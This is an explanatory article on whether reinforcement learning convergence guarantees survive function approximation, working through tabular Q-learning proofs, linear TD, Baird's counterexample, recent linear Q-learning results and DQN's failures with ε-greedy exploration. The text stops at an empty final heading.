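# Do convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning survive function approximation?

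## What does it mean to prove that a reinforcement learning policy converges?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to make a sequence of decisions from rewards. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, so it tries actions, observes what follows, and adjusts. Researchers have applied the method to problems including board games, robot control and the training of language models. They have also proved convergence theorems for some of its algorithms. Under stated conditions, the output of such an algorithm approaches the best possible one if the algorithm runs for long enough. The classical theorems concern programs that keep a table of numbers, while most large systems today use a neural network instead. How much of a theorem still holds with a neural network depends on what the theorem established, and "converges" can mean several different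 things.

### A machine that wears out

The theorems model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. For example, a factory machine is either good or worn, and each day the operator either runs it or repairs it. Running a good machine earns a reward of 1 and leaves it worn half the time. Running a worn machine earns 0.5 and leaves it worn. Repairing the machine earns nothing that day, and the machine is good the next morning.

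A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies one needs a way of adding up rewards over an endless future, and the usual device is a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to below 1 by which each further day of delay multiplies a reward. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on. The Q-function is finer: it gives the expected discounted reward from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy attains the highest possible value in every state at once, and its Q-function has the symbol Q⋆. For the machine, at γ = 0.9, the numbers are these:

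| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 1 | good or worn, half each | 6.90 |
| good | repair | 0 | good | 6.21 |
| worn | run | 0.5 | worn | 6.09 |
| worn | repair | 0 | good | 6.21 |

The optimal policy runs the good machine and repairs the worn one, though repairing the worn machine is better by only 0.12. The discount factor is part of the problem's definition. Below γ = 2/3, future rewards count for so little that the optimal policy never repairs the machine.

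### Why repeated updating has a single end point

If the operator knows all the probabilities, there is a simple way to compute Q⋆. Start from any table of guesses and replace every entry with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the next state. This replacement is the Bellman optimality operator, B:

(BQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max_b Q(s′,b), with the sum running over next states s′.

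Suppose two people start from different tables, Q and Q′, and measure their disagreement by the largest difference in any entry, written ‖Q − Q′‖ (the maximum norm). Both apply B. The rewards cancel when they compare results. At any next state the two maxima differ by no more than the largest difference between the entries, and averaging over next states cannot enlarge that. What remains carries a factor γ, so

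‖BQ − BQ′‖ ≤ γ ‖Q − Q′‖.

An operator with this property is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, a table that B leaves unchanged, and applying B repeatedly converges to it from any starting table. That fixed point is Q⋆. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) state in their survey, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, that a policy is optimal exactly when its Q-function satisfies this equation.

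Each sweep, or full pass over the table, multiplies the largest error by at most γ. To guarantee a hundredfold reduction, we need k sweeps, where k is the smallest integer with γᵏ ≤ 0.01. That is 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. The number of sweeps is roughly 4.6/(1 − γ), so a longer planning horizon requires proportionally more computation even when the model is fully known.

The argument also needs each entry to take exactly the value that B assigns to it. A table permits that.

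### Learning the table from experience

Usually nobody knows the probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, works from observed transitions instead. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′,b)].

The step size α sets how far the entry moves. If the entry for repairing a worn machine is 5, the best entry for a good machine is 6, and α = 0.1, then the bracket equals 5.4 and the entry moves from 5 to 5.04.

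Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q⋆ with probability 1 under the following conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and a look-up table holds a separate number for every pair.
- Rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. (They also sketched an extension to γ = 1 for processes that always end in an absorbing goal state.)
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
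- For each state-action pair separately, the step sizes lie between 0 and 1, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.

The step sizes must have an infinite sum so that an entry can move any distance from a bad initial guess, and their squares must have a finite sum so that the random errors shrink to zero. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions. A constant step size of 0.1, common in practice, fails the second, so in a random environment the entries keep fluctuating around their targets. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, point out that the infinite-sum condition already requires each entry to be visited infinitely often, since finitely many steps of size at most 1 cannot add up to infinity.

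Watkins and Dayan conceded that requiring infinitely many visits might seem strong, but noted that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with fewer. They also acknowledged that their proof assumes Q-values are stored in a lookup table. Watkins's thesis had shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations.

The theorem guarantees convergence in the limit but does not bound how long it takes. Belomestny and colleagues collect later finite-sample results that do. With a simulator that returns a sample for any state-action pair on request, Q-learning needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples to come within ε of optimal, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 at the same ε multiplies that figure by 10,000. When the agent has to learn from a single run of experience, the reciprocal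 of the rarest state-action pair's frequency replaces SA, so if that pair occurs once in a million steps, it contributes a factor of a million.

### How the proof works

The original proof is rather specific to Q-learning. Watkins and Dayan imagine each experience written on a card and build an artificial decision process from the deck. Taking an action in this process replays a past card drawn at random. The current Q-table is exactly optimal for this process, which comes to resemble the real one as the deck grows.

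Most later proofs take a more general route. Tsitsiklis, in 1994, treated Q-learning as a case of stochastic approximation, the theory of iterations that move towards a target they can observe only with noise. In the simplest setting every entry gets an update at every step. Write Δ for the table of errors, Q − Q⋆. Then

Δₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ) Δₜ + αₜ (BQₜ − Q⋆) + αₜ nₜ,

where the noise nₜ is the difference between the target the agent happened to sample and the average target. Because Q⋆ is the fixed point of B, the middle bracket is at most γ times the current error. The noise averages to zero given everything that came before, and bounded rewards keep it bounded.

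The error has some upper bound X, because bounded rewards also keep the table bounded. With γ = 0.9, the contraction pulls the error towards 0.9X or below. Since the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the accumulated effect of future noise shrinks and eventually stays below 0.04X. Since the step sizes have an infinite sum, the influence of the old error fades to zero. The error therefore eventually drops below 0.98X and stays there. Repeating the argument with each new bound multiplies it by 0.98 again, so the bounds converge to zero and so does the error.

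This argument, with its successively lower ceilings, follows the proof sketch in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026), which applies it to the related problem of reaching a target, using a weighted maximum norm. (A MEC, or maximal end component, is a largest set of states within which an agent can circulate forever under some policy.) The proof takes more care when an agent learns from a single stream of experience, because it updates only one entry at a time. Regehr and Ayoub credit Tsitsiklis with a proof that covers such irregular update schedules.

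### Proofs that a computer has checked

Proofs of this kind are easy to get slightly wrong. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) cites a peer-reviewed 2012 paper on a related algorithm, whose erratum suggests that a major result was entirely wrong. Zhang also cites a standard textbook whose second edition fixes a major gap in the first. One remedy is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof against formal definitions.

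The first formal proofs covered the exact algorithms, which involve no sampling noise. *CertRL* (2020) used the proof assistant Coq to give what its authors believed to be the first formal convergence proof for value iteration (the repeated sweeps described above) and policy iteration. Vajjha and colleagues formalised a general theorem on noisy iterations in 2022, and Chevallier did the same in another proof assistant in 2024, but neither completed a proof for Q-learning. Zhang completed one in November 2025 in the proof assistant Lean 4, for an agent learning from one continuous run of experience. One fact about conditional expectations, which a textbook would state in a line, took about 1,000 lines of code, a tenth of the project.

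The checked theorem is narrower than the 1992 theorem. It assumes that the agent follows one fixed policy throughout, that this policy can lead from every state-action pair to every other without falling into a fixed cycle, and that the step size at time t is 1/(t + 2) raised to a power between 2/3 and 1. Zhang describes the range of powers as an artefact of the proof technique. The fixed policy is a more substantial restriction, and Zhang expects that algorithms whose behaviour changes as they learn will need major additions to the framework.

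So the tabular theorem is about as secure as a result in this field can be. It remains a theorem about tables.

### Four things that "converges" can mean

Convergence can mean that the parameters, the numbers the algorithm adjusts, settle. In a table the parameters are the value estimates themselves, but elsewhere the two must be distinguished. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the values of a given policy by moving each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state. Linear TD stores a few weights and computes each value as a weighted sum of features of the state. Zhang also verified in Lean that these weights converge to a point called the TD fixed point.

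We can apply this to the machine under its optimal policy, using the crudest approximation, a single weight that serves as the value of both states. The theorem applies, and the weight converges to 6.67, while the true values are 6.90 and 6.21. Any test an engineer might run on the weight would show that training has converged, but the result is wrong for both states.

The values can converge to the right ones, which is what the Q-learning theorem delivers and what a settled weight does not. (Settled parameters are not even necessary for it, since neural networks with different weights can compute the same function.)

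The greedy policy can become optimal. This policy picks the action with the highest estimated Q-value in each state, and it is what one would deploy after training. If every estimate is within ε of Q⋆, the greedy action is worse than the best action by at most 2ε. The same loss can recur at every later step, discounted each time, so the total loss in value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which goes to zero as ε does. Belomestny and colleagues use a bound of this type to derive the optimality of the greedy policy from the convergence of Q-learning. The policy itself need not converge if two actions tie for best, because the choice may switch between them forever without reducing the value.

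With finitely many states and actions, the greedy policy becomes exactly optimal after a finite time, once ε is less than half the smallest gap between a best action and the next best. For the machine that gap is 0.12. Starting from a table of zeros, the contraction bound guarantees a small enough error after 45 sweeps. The greedy policy is already optimal after three, when the value of a good machine in the table is still 2.18 instead of 6.90, so a correct policy doesn't require correct values. With the single shared weight, however, errors in the values do make the policy worse. If both states have the value 6.67, running the worn machine appears to be worth 6.5 and repairing it 6.0, so the greedy policy stops repairing, and the true value of a worn machine falls from 6.21 to 5.

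Finally, convergence can mean that the policy used during learning becomes optimal. The Q-learning theorem does not guarantee this. An operator who decides by coin toss every day will visit every state-action pair infinitely often, so the table will converge to Q⋆, but the operator will still be choosing at random. Starting from a good machine, that policy has a value of 4.27, compared with 6.90 for an optimal policy, and this gap is the same after a million days as on the first. The usual measure of such losses is regret, the reward forgone by following the learning policy instead of an optimal one from the outset.

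For the acting policy to become optimal, exploration has to fade to zero, but slowly enough that the agent never stops trying any action. In the machine example, it is enough to choose at random with probability 1/n on the nth visit to a state and greedily otherwise. That probability goes to zero, but the sum of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is infinite, so the agent still tries each action infinitely often. Anyone who cares how an agent behaves during training needs this last kind of convergence or something like it, but the most famous theorem in the subject does not guarantee it.

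### From the table to the network

Ten sensors with a hundred possible readings each give 10²⁰ states. No table can hold that many, and no agent will visit them all once, let alone infinitely often. Practical systems therefore use function approximation, in which a parameterised function, such as a linear model or a neural network, represents the values or the policy. States share the function's parameters, so what the agent learns in one state affects its estimates in others. This is meant to help the agent cope with states it has never seen, but it also means that no state's estimate can be set independently of the rest.

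Two further distinctions matter once the table has gone. Bootstrapping means updating an estimate towards a target that contains another current estimate, as both Q-learning and TD learning do. The alternative is to wait and use the rewards that actually arrive. On-policy learning evaluates or improves a policy with that policy's own data, whereas off-policy learning uses data that another policy gathered. Q-learning is off-policy, which is why the coin-tossing operator can learn the optimal values. (Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly and need theorems of their own.)

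The deep Q-network (DQN) is the standard example of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Google DeepMind described it in 2015 and reported play comparable to that of a professional human games tester across 49 Atari games. Training on successive frames of a game would feed the network long runs of nearly identical data, so DQN keeps past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. The training targets also contain the network's own estimates, so every adjustment of the weights would shift them. DQN therefore computes its targets with a second copy of the network, the target network, which it updates only at intervals.

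Both devices are engineering fixes for instability, and neither restores the conditions of the 1992 theorem. *Reinforcement Learning*, an open textbook (Bista, 2026), lists the assumption that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks as a practical pitfall. DQN combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, and with all three the estimates can grow without limit.

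## Why does the proof fail when values are approximated?

The proof for a table relies on storing exactly the values that the Bellman operator produces. A function with shared parameters usually cannot represent those values, so an approximate method must replace them with the nearest ones it can represent. Even if this fitting step does not increase distances in the measure it uses, the Bellman operator contracts in a different measure, so alternating between updating and fitting can move the estimates away from the correct values indefinitely.

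### Two steps and two measures of distance

Most of the theory concerns linear approximation, as in linear TD, where the parameters θ are the feature weights. The problem appears even when estimating the values of one fixed policy, which avoids the maximum in Q-learning. The Bellman operator for a policy, T, replaces V(s) with the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. It contracts in the maximum norm for the same reason B does.

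The updated values TV rarely have the linear form, so the method fits them by least squares. If a fraction d(s) of the data comes from state s, the distance that matters for the fit is

‖v‖_d = √( Σ d(s) v(s)² ).

The projection Π maps TV to its best fit by dropping a perpendicular onto the set of functions that the features can represent. By Pythagoras's theorem, the foot of the perpendicular is never further from the origin than the original point. Projection is therefore non-expansive in this weighted norm, meaning that it never increases the distance between two inputs.

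Repeating both steps gives the iteration V ← ΠTV. If it converges, its limit is a solution of the projected Bellman equation, V = ΠTV. Convergence would follow if ΠT were a contraction. T shrinks distances in the maximum norm, but Π may stretch them in that norm. In the weighted norm, Π does not stretch distances, but T may.

### An example with two states

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads to itself. Every reward is 0 and γ = 0.99. The features are 1 and 2, so a single parameter θ gives state 1 the value θ and state 2 the value 2θ. In the data, state 1 has weight 0.99 and state 2 has weight 0.01.

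The true value of both states is 0, and θ = 0 represents it exactly. There is no approximation error at all. Starting from θ = 1, one round of updating and fitting does this:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest entry | Weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.01 |
| After the Bellman operator | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| After projection | 1.94 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 1.97 |

The Bellman operator reduces the largest entry from 2 to 1.98, as the theorem promises, and then the projection nearly doubles it. In the weighted norm the projection shortens the vector slightly, but the Bellman operator has already nearly doubled it. The parameter goes from 1 to 1.94, and after ten rounds it is about 760. (A target network that changes only after each fit has converged produces exactly this iteration, as Kang shows, so it is no cure here.)

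Temporal-difference learning takes small steps instead of fitting completely. After a move from s to s′ it changes θ by α φ(s) [r + γφ(s′)θ − φ(s)θ], where φ(s) is the feature of state s. Averaged over the data, the change is −αAθ, with

A = 0.99 × 1 × (1 − 1.98) + 0.01 × 2 × (2 − 1.98) ≈ −0.97.

Because A is negative, θ grows. At α = 0.1, the average update multiplies θ by 1.097, and 100 such updates multiply it by more than 10,000. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it. The decreasing step sizes that the tabular theorem requires also slow the growth without stopping it, because their sum is infinite.

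θ diverges because the two states share it. An update at state 1 raises θ toward the target 1.98θ, but each unit added to θ adds 1.98 to the target, so the gap widens. Only updates at state 2 lower θ, and they are both small and rare. A table would converge on the same data. Its entry for state 2 would shrink a little on each rare visit, regardless of updates at state 1, and the entry for state 1 would follow it to zero.

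The data weights matter just as much. Left to run, this system visits state 1 once and then stays in state 2, so the long-run weights are 0 and 1. Then A = 2 × (2 − 1.98) = +0.04, and θ halves about every 173 updates at α = 0.1. A turns negative once state 1 supplies more than about 3.9% of the data. Because the system has only one action, "off-policy" here refers to the proportions of the states, not to a different choice of actions. If an engineer restarts the system in state 1 every 20 steps but still computes targets as though it never restarted, state 1 gets a weight of 5%, which is enough to make θ diverge.

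### Why on-policy learning still converges

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear TD converges with probability 1 when it learns from a single endless run of the policy it evaluates. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the process must not cycle through states with a fixed period. In such a run, the fraction of the data that comes from each state approaches the stationary distribution, which one more step of the process leaves unchanged.

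Stationarity removes the conflict between the norms. Take two value functions that differ by v. After the Bellman operator they differ at state s by γ times the average of v over the next states. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the squared weighted norm of the new difference is at most

γ² Σ d(s) P(s′|s) v(s′)², with the sum running over s and s′.

If d is stationary, summing d(s)P(s′|s) over s gives d(s′), and the expression equals γ²‖v‖_d². The Bellman operator then contracts in the same norm in which the projection is non-expansive, so their composition also contracts and the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution. In the two-state example, the weights 0.99 and 0.01 are not stationary, because every next state is state 2. An error in state 2 has a weight of 0.01 before the update and 1 after it.

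The same fact covers the small steps. Under stationary weights, the current and next feature values have the same mean square, so the next value, multiplied by γ, cannot outweigh the current one. A is therefore at least (1 − γ) times the mean squared feature. In the two-state example, this bound is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, which matches the value found above.

The limit is generally not the best fit to the true values, but it cannot be arbitrarily worse. Let V be the true values and V̂ the limit. The line from V to ΠV is perpendicular to the representable functions, so

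‖V̂ − V‖² = ‖V̂ − ΠV‖² + ‖ΠV − V‖².

Since V̂ = ΠTV̂ and ΠV = ΠTV, the contraction property limits the first term on the right to γ²‖V̂ − V‖². Rearranging gives

‖V̂ − V‖ ≤ ‖ΠV − V‖ / √(1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.99, the factor is about 7. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) states the theorem for this form of TD with the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at the same discount factor. Its proof uses the triangle inequality where Pythagoras's theorem gives a tighter bound.

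Both factors describe the worst case. For the machine with one shared weight, the limit of 6.67 is the best fit under the stationary distribution, so bootstrapping adds no error. The contraction can also be much stronger than the theorem guarantees. Rawat computed a shrinkage factor of 0.52 in a small engine-replacement problem with γ = 0.9. However, the error is an average weighted by visits, so a small error doesn't guarantee accurate values in states that the policy rarely enters.

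### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

The two-state example has only one parameter, but training can also fail with several, as a counterexample Baird published in 1995 shows. It has six states in a star. States 1 to 5 each lead to state 6, and state 6 leads to itself. Every reward is zero. Each state's value combines a weight shared by all states with a weight of its own, and training uses all six transitions equally often.

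Suppose that state 6 has the value 10, the others have the value 1, and γ = 0.99. The target for every state is then 9.9, so the error is +8.9 at each outer state and −0.1 at state 6. The shared weight therefore receives five large increases for each small decrease. Raising it also raises the value of state 6, which raises all the targets. Rawat recounts that the weights grow without bound from some starting points of this kind. If the data followed the policy's own long-run distribution, nearly all of it would come from state 6, and the decreases would outweigh the increases.

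Since every state has its own weight, this function can represent any six values, so projection discards nothing. A learner that fitted each set of targets completely before computing the next would be performing ordinary value iteration and would converge. Small gradient steps diverge on the same problem because each step also changes the estimates of states it was not meant to correct.

Small-step learning can also converge where complete fitting diverges. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives an example with the same two-state transitions and lopsided data, but with features 1 and −10 and γ = 0.9. Complete fitting multiplies the parameter by about −4 in every round, whereas small-step learning at α = 0.1 reaches the correct answer in one average update. A proof that one procedure converges therefore doesn't show that the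 other does, even though both have the same fixed points.

Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. Removing any one of them makes the two-state example converge. With a table, the estimates converge as described above. Without bootstrapping, the targets are the observed rewards, which are all zero, so θ goes to zero under any data weights. With on-policy weights, A is positive, so θ converges. Even when all three are present, divergence is possible but not certain. With the original weights of 0.99 and 0.01, θ still converges for any γ below about 0.51. The guarantee for on-policy data applies only to evaluating a fixed policy with linear functions.

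### When linear Q-learning converges

Q-learning's target uses the value of whichever action looks best at the next state, and that choice depends on θ. The policy in the target therefore changes during learning, while the data come from a different, exploratory policy, so no single stationary distribution can make the norms match. Lee and Lim note that the projected Bellman equation with a maximum may have no solution or several solutions.

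Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, found a condition under which linear Q-learning nevertheless converges with probability 1. The agent follows a fixed policy that tries every action. Write Σ for the average of φφᵀ, the products of the features with one another, over the states and actions in the data. Write Σ*(θ) for the same average when the actions are the greedy ones for θ. The condition is that, for some η > 0 and every θ,

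Σ ≥ 2(1 + η) γ² Σ*(θ),

where the inequality has to hold along every direction in parameter space. The proof follows two copies of the parameters from different starting points. Fitting the data draws them together at a rate that depends on Σ, while bootstrapping can drive them apart at a rate that depends on Σ*(θ), and the condition ensures that the fitting prevails.

This condition is restrictive. If the features have the same norm for all actions, the two matrices have the same trace, and the inequality can hold only for γ below 1/√2, about 0.71. With γ at 0.71, a reward ten steps away is discounted to about 3% of its value. For a table with two actions, γ must be below 0.5. Either action can be the greedy one, so the data must contain each with probability at least 2(1 + η)γ², and one of the two probabilities is at most a half. Watkins and Dayan proved convergence for this table at every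 γ below 1, so the condition is far from necessary. Melo and colleagues say it will seldom hold in practice.

The condition printed in the 2008 proceedings is wrong, and the formula above comes from a corrected version of the paper posted in 2026. According to its acknowledgements, this version corrects the condition, its proof, and an update rule for a variant of the algorithm. It also makes the assumptions more precise and revises the proof of the paper's other theorem.

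The other theorem concerns SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning whose target uses the value of the agent's next action instead of the maximum value over actions. Melo and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and a fixed minimum of exploration, linear SARSA converges if the policy varies smoothly enough with θ. A nearly greedy policy doesn't vary smoothly enough, because a tiny change in θ can switch its preferred action. The proof therefore no longer applies as exploration falls to zero, though exploration would have to fall to zero for the acting policy to become optimal.

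### Results from 2025 and 2026

Since the counterexamples, many researchers have believed that linear Q-learning may diverge without modification. Meyn showed in 2024 that its parameters ultimately stay bounded with probability 1. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) gives a rate at which the parameters approach a bounded set in mean square. The result holds for the unmodified algorithm, and it does not assume that the function class can represent every Bellman update or that the data come from a nearly optimal policy. It does require the agent to explore by mixing uniformly random actions with a softmax policy, which prefers actions with higher estimates. The temperature that sets the strength of this preference must adapt during learning.

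This is compatible with the counterexamples because they set the data weights independently of the estimates, while in the theorem the data come from a policy that responds to the estimates. Convergence to a bounded set is still a much weaker guarantee than convergence to a point. The parameters may keep moving within the set indefinitely, and the theorem does not guarantee that they come close to representing Q⋆ or a good policy.

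Lee and Lim offer a test for convergence to a point. If two parameter vectors differ by Δ, then after one average update they differ by MΔ, where the matrix M depends on how the greedy actions change between them. M is always a mixture of matrices from a finite family, which has one matrix for each deterministic policy. The family's joint spectral radius is the fastest long-run growth per step that products of its matrices can have. If it is below 1, the projected Bellman equation has a unique solution and the average update converges to it exponentially fast. In the two-state example at α = 0.1, the family has a single 1×1 matrix, which equals 1.097 for the lopsided data and 0.996 for the on-policy data.

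A problem can fail the test even if Q-learning would converge on it, because the test covers sequences of matrices that no actual run would produce. Lee and Lim show that the test can still be less conservative than a bound based on looking one step ahead. The larger obstacle is that the test is hard to run. A problem with only twenty states and two actions per state has more than a million deterministic policies, and computing the matrices requires transition probabilities, which Q-learning is designed not to need.

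Another approach is to choose an approximation that cannot increase distances in the maximum norm. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) replaces the least-squares projection with two maps. One reconstructs a Q-function from coefficients, and the other compresses an updated Q-function back into coefficients by taking weighted averages. If neither map increases the largest difference between two inputs, the full cycle of reconstruction, update and compression contracts by a factor of γ, and the original proof holds however the data are weighted. The idea goes back to Gordon (1995). Wang extends it to infinitely many coefficients and to learning from one continuous run, with an error that falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps.

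One application is a frozen pretrained network in which only the output layer learns. The amount of data required then depends on how many distinct response patterns the network's neurons have, which can be far fewer than the number of neurons. The restriction is on the features. The machine's single shared weight is admissible, but the pair 1 and 2 is not admissible as it stands, because reconstruction would double any difference in θ. Wang guarantees that the result is close to Q⋆ only up to the error of the representation.

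### Repairs and what they give up

Baird proposed a remedy along with his counterexample. Ordinary TD treats its target as a constant when it computes a gradient, although the target also depends on the parameters. The residual gradient method differentiates both the estimate and the target, so it performs true gradient descent on the squared difference between them. In the two-state example that difference is 0.98θ at state 1, and reducing its square can only bring θ towards zero.

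The method can be slow. With on-policy data in the same example, it moves θ a hundredth as fast as TD does at the same step size. It also needs two independent samples of the next state from the same state and action, because the gradient contains a product of two averages. A simulator can supply both, but a real machine makes only one transition each time it visits a state. Using a single sample twice adds γ² times the variance of the next state's value to the quantity being minimised, which pushes the estimates too close together. For the worn machine, even a full table that learns this way from the optimal policy's own data settles at 6.85 and 6.31, when the true values are 6.90 and 6.21.

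Gradient temporal-difference methods, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2009, need only one sample. They minimise the weighted norm of ΠTV − V, the amount by which the estimates fail to satisfy the projected Bellman equation. They learn a second set of parameters, w, to predict the TD error from the features, then use that prediction to change θ in proportion to (φ(s) − γφ(s′)) φ(s)w. In the two-state example, the average TD update is +0.97θ, which has the wrong sign. Dividing by the mean squared feature, 1.03, gives w = 0.94θ. The average change in θ is then proportional to A × w = −0.97 × 0.94θ, or −0.91θ. The second factor of A reverses the sign, so θ shrinks.

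With linear features, these methods converge off-policy, but they need twice as many parameters and a second step size to tune. They also lose the error bound, which depended on stationary data. Suppose that state 2 gives a reward of 0.02, so that the true values are 1.98 and 2, and that the data weights are 0.04 and 0.96. A θ of about 1.01 would fit nearly all the data well, but the solution of the projected Bellman equation is θ = −48. A gradient TD method will converge to that solution, which gives values of −48 and −96.

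Regularisation is a simpler remedy. Rawat describes a 2024 version of Q-learning by Lim and Lee that subtracts η times the parameters at each update. This shrinks the projection, and a large enough η restores the contraction. In the two-state example with the original data weights, A + η replaces A, so any η above 0.97 ensures convergence. But regularisation also moves the fixed point. If the rewards are −0.98 in state 1 and 0.02 in state 2, the true values are 1 and 2, which θ = 1 again represents exactly. The regularised method instead converges to θ = −0.97/(η − 0.97), which is negative for every η that stabilises it. At η = 2, θ converges to −0.94, and the estimated values of the two states are −0.94 and −1.88.

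## If training does not diverge, does it end in a good policy?

Even when the parameters stay bounded, the resulting policy can be bad, and the agent can keep switching between policies. One reason is the way agents explore. Under the standard rule, ε-greedy exploration, the agent has probability 1 − ε of taking the action that looks best, and otherwise it picks an action at random. With two actions and ε = 0.05, an agent in a given state picks the better-looking action 97.5% of the time and the other 2.5% of the time.

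A tiny change in the parameters can reverse the ranking of two actions, which immediately swaps how often the agent chooses each one. The agent then visits states in different proportions, so the data and the average update also change abruptly. This is harmless when the values are stored in a table, but when states share parameters, the proportions also affect where the estimates settle. A policy can therefore generate data that make a different policy look better.

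### Runs that end worse than they began

Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) studied this problem for DQN and related methods in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*. In a later version of the paper, *Does DQN Learn?*, they trained DQN on 100 randomly generated MDPs with 10 states and 10 actions each, starting from randomly initialized networks. More than half of the runs ended with a worse policy than the initial one, and about 20% ended with a much worse one.

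A randomly initialized network gives a more or less arbitrary policy. Replacing it with another arbitrary policy would give a worse one about half the time, so by this count training did no better than a fresh random draw. The count does not measure how much the policy improved in the runs where it did. Each problem has only 100 state-action pairs, and a table of 100 numbers would converge to Q⋆.

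Gopalan and Thoppe explain such failures with a smaller example that has two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.05, and a linear Q-function with two parameters. One of the features is the optimal Q-function, Q⋆, so the parameters (1, 0) represent it exactly. The learner keeps DQN's replay buffer and target network. Three runs start from the same parameters, whose greedy policy is already optimal. One run converges to Q⋆, another converges to a worse policy, and the third ends up alternating between two suboptimal policies.

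The probabilities, rewards and features that they list are enough to work out why. As long as one policy stays greedy, the average update is linear and pulls the parameters towards a fixed point, which Gopalan and Thoppe call a landmark. There is one landmark for each of the four deterministic policies:

| Greedy action in states 1 and 2 | True values of states 1 and 2 | Landmark | Greedy actions at the landmark |
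|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (optimal) | 2.58, 1.91 | (1, 0) | 2 and 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.39, −0.55 | (0.23, −0.59) | 2 and 2 |
| 1 and 1 | −1.34, −1.52 | (−0.61, −0.14) | 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 2 | −2.38, −2.76 | (−1.18, 0.69) | 1 and 1 |

The optimal policy is greedy at its own landmark, so a run that gets close enough to that landmark stays there. But the same is true of the policy that always takes action 2, although its value in state 1 is only 0.39. More data will not move a run away from this policy, because the policy generates the data, which then confirm the estimates it depends on.

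The two policies that take action 1 in state 1 are worse still, and each has its landmark in the region where the other is greedy. When action 1 looks better in state 2, that state and action supply 43.5% of the data, and the updates push the parameters towards the region where action 2 looks better. Once they cross into it, the share falls to 1.5%, and the updates push them back. The run therefore moves along the border between the two regions until the opposing pushes cancel, at about (−1.07, 0.20). At that point the worst of the four policies is greedy for about 89% of the updates. Smaller steps reduce the swings in the parameters, but the greedy policy keeps switching because the parameters remain on the border.

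The step size in this experiment is 2 divided by the update number, so the first few steps are very large. That is probably why chance in the early samples can make runs from the same starting point end so differently.

### How to describe a point on the border

The usual way to analyse a learning rule is to replace its small noisy steps with a smooth motion that follows the average update. An ordinary differential equation describes this motion by giving one direction at each point, but this fails on a border where the direction changes abruptly.

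Suppose a parameter θ falls at rate 1 when it is positive and rises at rate 1 otherwise. With shrinking steps, it settles at 0. But the rule gives a rate of +1 at 0, so no solution of the differential equation can start at 0 or stay there. A differential inclusion solves this by allowing a set of directions at each point. At 0 it allows every rate between −1 and 1, including 0, so θ can stay there. With more parameters, the inclusion allows any weighted average of the directions on the two sides of a border. At a resting point on the border, the weights correspond to the share of time the learner spends on each side, which is where the 89% above comes from.

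Gopalan and Thoppe prove that linear Q-learning and linear SARSA with ε-greedy exploration eventually follow such an inclusion. If the parameters stay bounded during a run, they converge with probability 1 to a set in which a solution of the inclusion can remain forever. The proof assumes that the features are linearly independent, that the step sizes shrink in the usual way, and that under every ε-greedy policy the agent can get from any state to any other without falling into a fixed cycle. The proof also covers an idealised replay buffer and target network.

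In the two-state example, these sets are the two stable landmarks, the resting point on the border, and an unstable point that runs move away from. Gopalan and Thoppe do not formally prove that there are no others. The inclusion does not depend on the length of the replay buffer, the refresh rate of the target network or the step sizes, so tuning them cannot add or remove a possible end point, though it may change how often runs reach each one.

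The same analysis shows why learning with a table can stop only at Q⋆. The updates also change abruptly at the borders, but every direction that the inclusion allows reduces the largest error in the table. With shared parameters, there may be no error measure that always decreases, even if the function can represent Q⋆.

In a second example with two states, linear DQN converges in every run, always to the worst of the four deterministic policies, so repeating the training would not reveal the problem. From the published numbers, that policy has a value of −4.36 in state 1, compared with −0.34 for the best policy. The features cannot represent Q⋆, but they can represent the optimal policy, which is greedy under the parameters (−0.1, −1).

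### Chattering before and after the theorem

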